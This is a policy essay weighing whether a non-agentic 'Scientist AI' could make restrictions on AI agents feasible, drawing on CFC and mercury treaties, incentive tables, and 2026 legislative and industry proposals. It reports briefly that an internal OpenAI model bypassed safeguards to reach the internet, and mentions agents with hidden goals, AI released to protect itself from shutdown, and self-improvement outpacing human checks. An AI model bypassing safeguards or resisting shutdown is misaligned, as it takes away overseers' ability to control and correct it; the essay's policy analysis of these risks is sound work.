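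Other groups have built working systems that do parts of the job, though not on Bengio's design. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, has built Theorizer, which generates scientific theories, and CodeScientist, which writes experiments as computer code and runs them. With systems like Theorizer, automated theory generation is at about stage two. These systems do not show that a general predictor would stay free of goals, or how much worse it would do than an agent on the same work.

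## Would a non-agentic substitute make restrictions on AI agents feasible?

If people could get most of the benefits of AI without agents, restricting agents would deprive them of much less. A cancer laboratory could keep a system that proposes causes and ranks drugs, and would lose only the system's ability to act on its own advice. Firms would have less reason to fight the restriction, and more governments could accept it.

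Lowering the cost of a restriction matters a good deal when nobody can measure the size of the hazard. Suppose an AI disaster would cost 1,000 and a restriction would prevent it. If the restriction costs 100, only people who put the chance of disaster above 10 per cent have reason to support it. If a substitute cuts the cost to 20, that threshold falls to 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, above 10 per cent. A less costly restriction could also attract people who are much less worried, without changing their minds about the danger.

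The restriction would still cost something, since Bengio and colleagues concede that many of the tasks people do require agency.

### Speeding up the safer technology

Funding research so that non-agentic AI arrives before the most dangerous agents would be an example of differential technology development. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development*, by Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, describes defensive, safety and substitute technologies as three kinds that reduce risk. Its example of a substitute is low-emission energy, which makes it easier to give up fossil fuels. The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and the paper finds that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024),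 renames the idea but keeps the argument about timing.

A Scientist AI would be both a substitute for agents and a guardrail that blocks their dangerous actions. These roles could conflict, because a guardrail would make agents safer and easier to sell. In the rule H > V − S + C, a substitute raises S, but a guardrail lowers H, the harm that a restriction would avoid. Lower harm is welcome if the guardrail works, but a government that funded the research to make a ban easier might find that the resulting product makes a ban seem unnecessary.

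### What if somebody else builds agents?

The main objection to this idea is that a safe predictor in one laboratory does not stop another laboratory from building agents, and the objection is correct. The substitute is meant to reduce what the parties to a joint restriction would have to give up. Enforcement has to come from other measures, as it did under the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions.

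A substitute also reduces the amount of enforcement needed, which strengthens the reply slightly. Suppose five developers each gain 100 a year from agents, and each developer's agents do an expected 20 of harm to each of the five, including their own developer. If nobody restricts agents, each developer gains 100 and suffers an expected 100 of harm.

| | No substitute | Substitute worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
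| What each gains from a joint restriction | 0 | 40 |
| What one developer loses by restricting alone | 80 | 40 |
| What one developer gains by breaking a joint restriction | 80 | 40 |

The substitute makes the joint restriction worth having and halves the penalty needed to protect it. Restricting alone still doesn't pay.

But these figures assume that agents are worth the same to a developer whether or not its rivals have them. If having the only agents were worth 300, because of the military or commercial lead they gave, a developer that broke the restriction would gain 280 without the substitute and 240 with it. Compliance would then depend almost entirely on enforcement.

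Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about such a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A non-agentic substitute would address only the second reason. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his real obstacle is enforcement. If not, either he gives the lost benefits heavy weight, in which case a good substitute might change his answer, or he is confident enough about safety to see no need for a substitute.

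### Uses that depend on agents

The United States could ban CFC sprays early because pumps and hydrocarbon sprays were already on sale. A predictor could take over mostly those uses of AI where people want an answer.

Some work that looks agentic may need very little agency. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Claude Mythos 5 designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computing tasks. The model proposed designs and revised them using feedback from an automated evaluator, with no person involved between rounds. A fixed program could run the same loop around a predictor, since the only action is to submit a design for scoring. The resulting system would technically be an agent, but it could do almost nothing else. Developers can also narrow what an AI knows, what it may do and how far ahead it can plan, as Bengio and colleagues discuss. For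 many uses, a narrow agent of this kind may be a more realistic substitute for a general agent than a pure predictor is, and it is much closer to being ready.

Agents are harder to replace in software, since a predictor would leave programmers to carry out every step. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That figure somewhat overstates the dependence on agents, because it counts all the code Claude writes, however little freedom the model has while writing it.

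Developers would miss agents most in AI research, which is also the use that worries them most. If models can build better models without people, a process called recursive self-improvement, AI could advance faster than anyone can check it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Governments could make large cuts in CFCs by starting with the uses that were easy to replace and leaving refrigerators for later, but a restriction on AI agents that exempted AI research would leave much of the danger in place.

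### Who would profit from the substitute?

DuPont backed a treaty on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. No leading AI company has a similar expectation of selling non-agentic AI as a replacement for agents. The most developed design belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that started with about $30 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 2,700 times as much, when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nielsen describes the larger problem as aligning a society's institutions, including its markets, with safer technology. The market currently pays much more for agents than for non-agentic AI.

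Companies could profit from a restriction in other ways. A shared rule would protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued in effect in Freedom Bunker that big laboratories can afford the lawyers and will use the rules to keep others out. However, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at the frontier. That would spare most newcomers until they caught up.

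Companies' lobbying is better evidence than their publications. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on social media that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now says he will make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. If Anthropic lobbies for it, the company will be accepting a restriction without having a substitute to sell, which DuPont never did.

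### Is agency a by-product?

Enriched uranium is hazardous, but some governments want it for its own sake, so fuel from abroad does not satisfy them. Agency in AI is partly similar, because users want systems that can act, and a predictor cannot. But hardly anyone wants a system with hidden goals, so that danger is a by-product for most users, and they would lose nothing from a substitute that removed only that.

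Governments may also want the power that advanced agents would give them over rivals. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to be using the word as a grander name for AI in general, so the remark is better evidence that he sees AI as something to win than that he plans to build machines beyond human control. No substitute would satisfy the few people who, according to Bengio and colleagues, may deliberately release AI that protects itself from shutdown, whether for gain, out of malice or because they want it to replace humanity.

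### Could anyone detect a violation?

Scientists can measure CFCs and HFCs in the air, but AI agents leave no such trace. A regulator might notice a company selling agents, but not one using them only for its own research.

Computing power is easier to watch. Amodei supports a bill for closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, which lawmakers were trying to add to a defence bill at the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Tracking could show where somebody has enough chips to train a large model, but not whether the chips are training an agent or a predictor. Even if inspectors knew it was a predictor, a short program could still turn it into an agent.

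So inspectors would have to work inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Zvi writes that neither has fully delivered, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from the same month, recommended similar steps across the industry. Inspections in China would be harder to arrange. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's warning that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

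### How many would have to agree?

A restriction on AI agents would at first have to cover fewer parties than restrictions on most other hazards have. A handful of American companies build the most advanced models. Amodei estimates that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. A US restriction could therefore cover most frontier development for a while, but a long one would need China's participation.

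AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and then trying to extend them. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had called for international action. AI Futures Project argues that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, foreign competition is less of an obstacle to American restrictions than it was for CFCs, where European producers could take over the business that Americans gave up.

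Competition among the American companies may be the more immediate problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains that the company makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

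### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrained themselves in 2026 without a non-agentic substitute. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

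The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, so six such waits would total 12 weeks. Six of the waits that Amodei wants from Congress would add 12 to 18 months if each delayed the next model by its full length. Smaller experiments continue during Anthropic's present delay, so it sets progress back by somewhat less than six weeks.

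These measures show that companies will accept a short delay when something has gone wrong or when they fear it will. They are weaker evidence of whether companies would accept a lasting restriction on agents, because every company involved kept the right to build and sell agents afterwards. A ban on agents would end much of the revenue that a delay only postpones.

The pressure of 2026 hasn't led to much research on substitutes either. Anthropic is moving more than a hundred further employees to alignment (the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. This work is sensible, but nearly all of it is about making agents safer. A firm deadline for ending some use of agents would give companies a reason to look for substitutes, as the expected CFC treaty did. No such deadline exists at the end of 2026. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November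 elections, which makes legislation more likely, but Trump opposes broad limits and can veto a bill until January 2029.

### What the proposals rely on

Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to build AI safely from the ability to hold back when safety requires it. He calls the second ability "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Most current proposals aim directly at restraint and do not include substitutes.

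The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Congress of the time.

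A ban's definition of the prohibited technology could also cover the substitute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A very good Scientist AI would fit that description even if it never acted. The sponsors' outline mentions no exception for systems that only answer questions.

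OpenAI's proposal has a similar flaw. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to pass certain limits until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Denar's *Главниот истражувач на OpenAI предлага построги контроли врз вештачката интелигенција*. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, not how agentic it is. Bengio's design does not continue text, so the measure might not apply to it directly, but any limit on predictive skill would restrict what a non-agentic system is built to do.

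Other proposals have different targets. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), another Sanders bill, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A draft by Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quotes a statement from Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

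| Proposal | What it would restrict | Role of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's 2023 essay | Powerful autonomous AI, unless someone proves it safe | Central |
| Statement by Bengio, Hinton and others | Superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None named |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence for good, advanced AI until rules exist | None named, and the ban might cover it |
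| Data-centre bill | New data centres, until Congress acts | None, though a substitute would need data centres too |
| Amodei | Models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety, and the early use of new models in AI research | None |
| OpenAI | Models beyond successive thresholds, until safeguards are adequate | None, and the limits might cover it |

Only Bengio's essay pairs a restriction with a replacement. The other sources may not do so because the substitute is still at an early stage. No Scientist AI exists yet, whereas a legislator in 1974 could point to roll-on deodorant as an alternative to aerosol sprays.

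### Three ways to restrict agents

Lawmakers who wanted to use a substitute could borrow from earlier restrictions.

**An availability condition** would restrict agents in a field such as drug discovery once an official body found that non-agentic systems could do the work. To avoid a dispute like the one over unleaded aviation fuel, the law could define the threshold in advance. For example, the substitute might have to reach 90 per cent of the agents' score on a published set of tasks, cost no more than twice as much, and be available from at least two suppliers. Aircraft engines that needed 100-octane fuel in 2014 still need it today, but agents keep improving. A non-agentic system that matched this year's agents might fall well short of next year's, so the restriction might never begin. The law could instead fix the standard at the level agents had reached when it passed, but users would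 then lose any improvements agents had made since.

The statement on superintelligence reverses this condition, so that a ban comes first and ends when scientists agree that the technology is safe. This puts the burden of proof on developers. Its weakness is that requiring "consensus" could let a small group of scientists keep the ban in place after most others were satisfied that the technology was safe. In California, a consensus requirement let manufacturers block a substitute.

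**Use-by-use limits** would prohibit agents for some tasks and allow them for others. The mercury treaty began with the uses that had the best substitutes, but the AI proposals begin with the most dangerous uses. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. Anthropic's 14-day rule is another such limit, since it covers research on more capable models and exempts safety work. Both are easier to justify than a general ban but hard to police, because the same agent can do any of these jobs and a regulator has to monitor how people use it rather than what they sell. Research into how a model works can also help people improve it, so a company could describe much of its research as safety work.

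Regulators would also have to judge which models are dangerous enough to restrict. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably do this yet, so case-by-case approval might only give risky models an official endorsement.

**A technology-forcing deadline** could prohibit the use of AI agents to develop more capable AI after, say, January 2030, whether or not substitutes were ready. Companies could apply for exemptions, but these would expire after a fixed period, as they do under the mercury treaty. This design would do the most to encourage research on non-agentic systems, because companies could no longer count on using agents for this work. It is also the riskiest, because the deadline could arrive before the substitute, as California's did for electric cars. A company that expected Congress to give way if that happened,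 or the next president to stop enforcing the rule, would have little reason to start work on the substitute.
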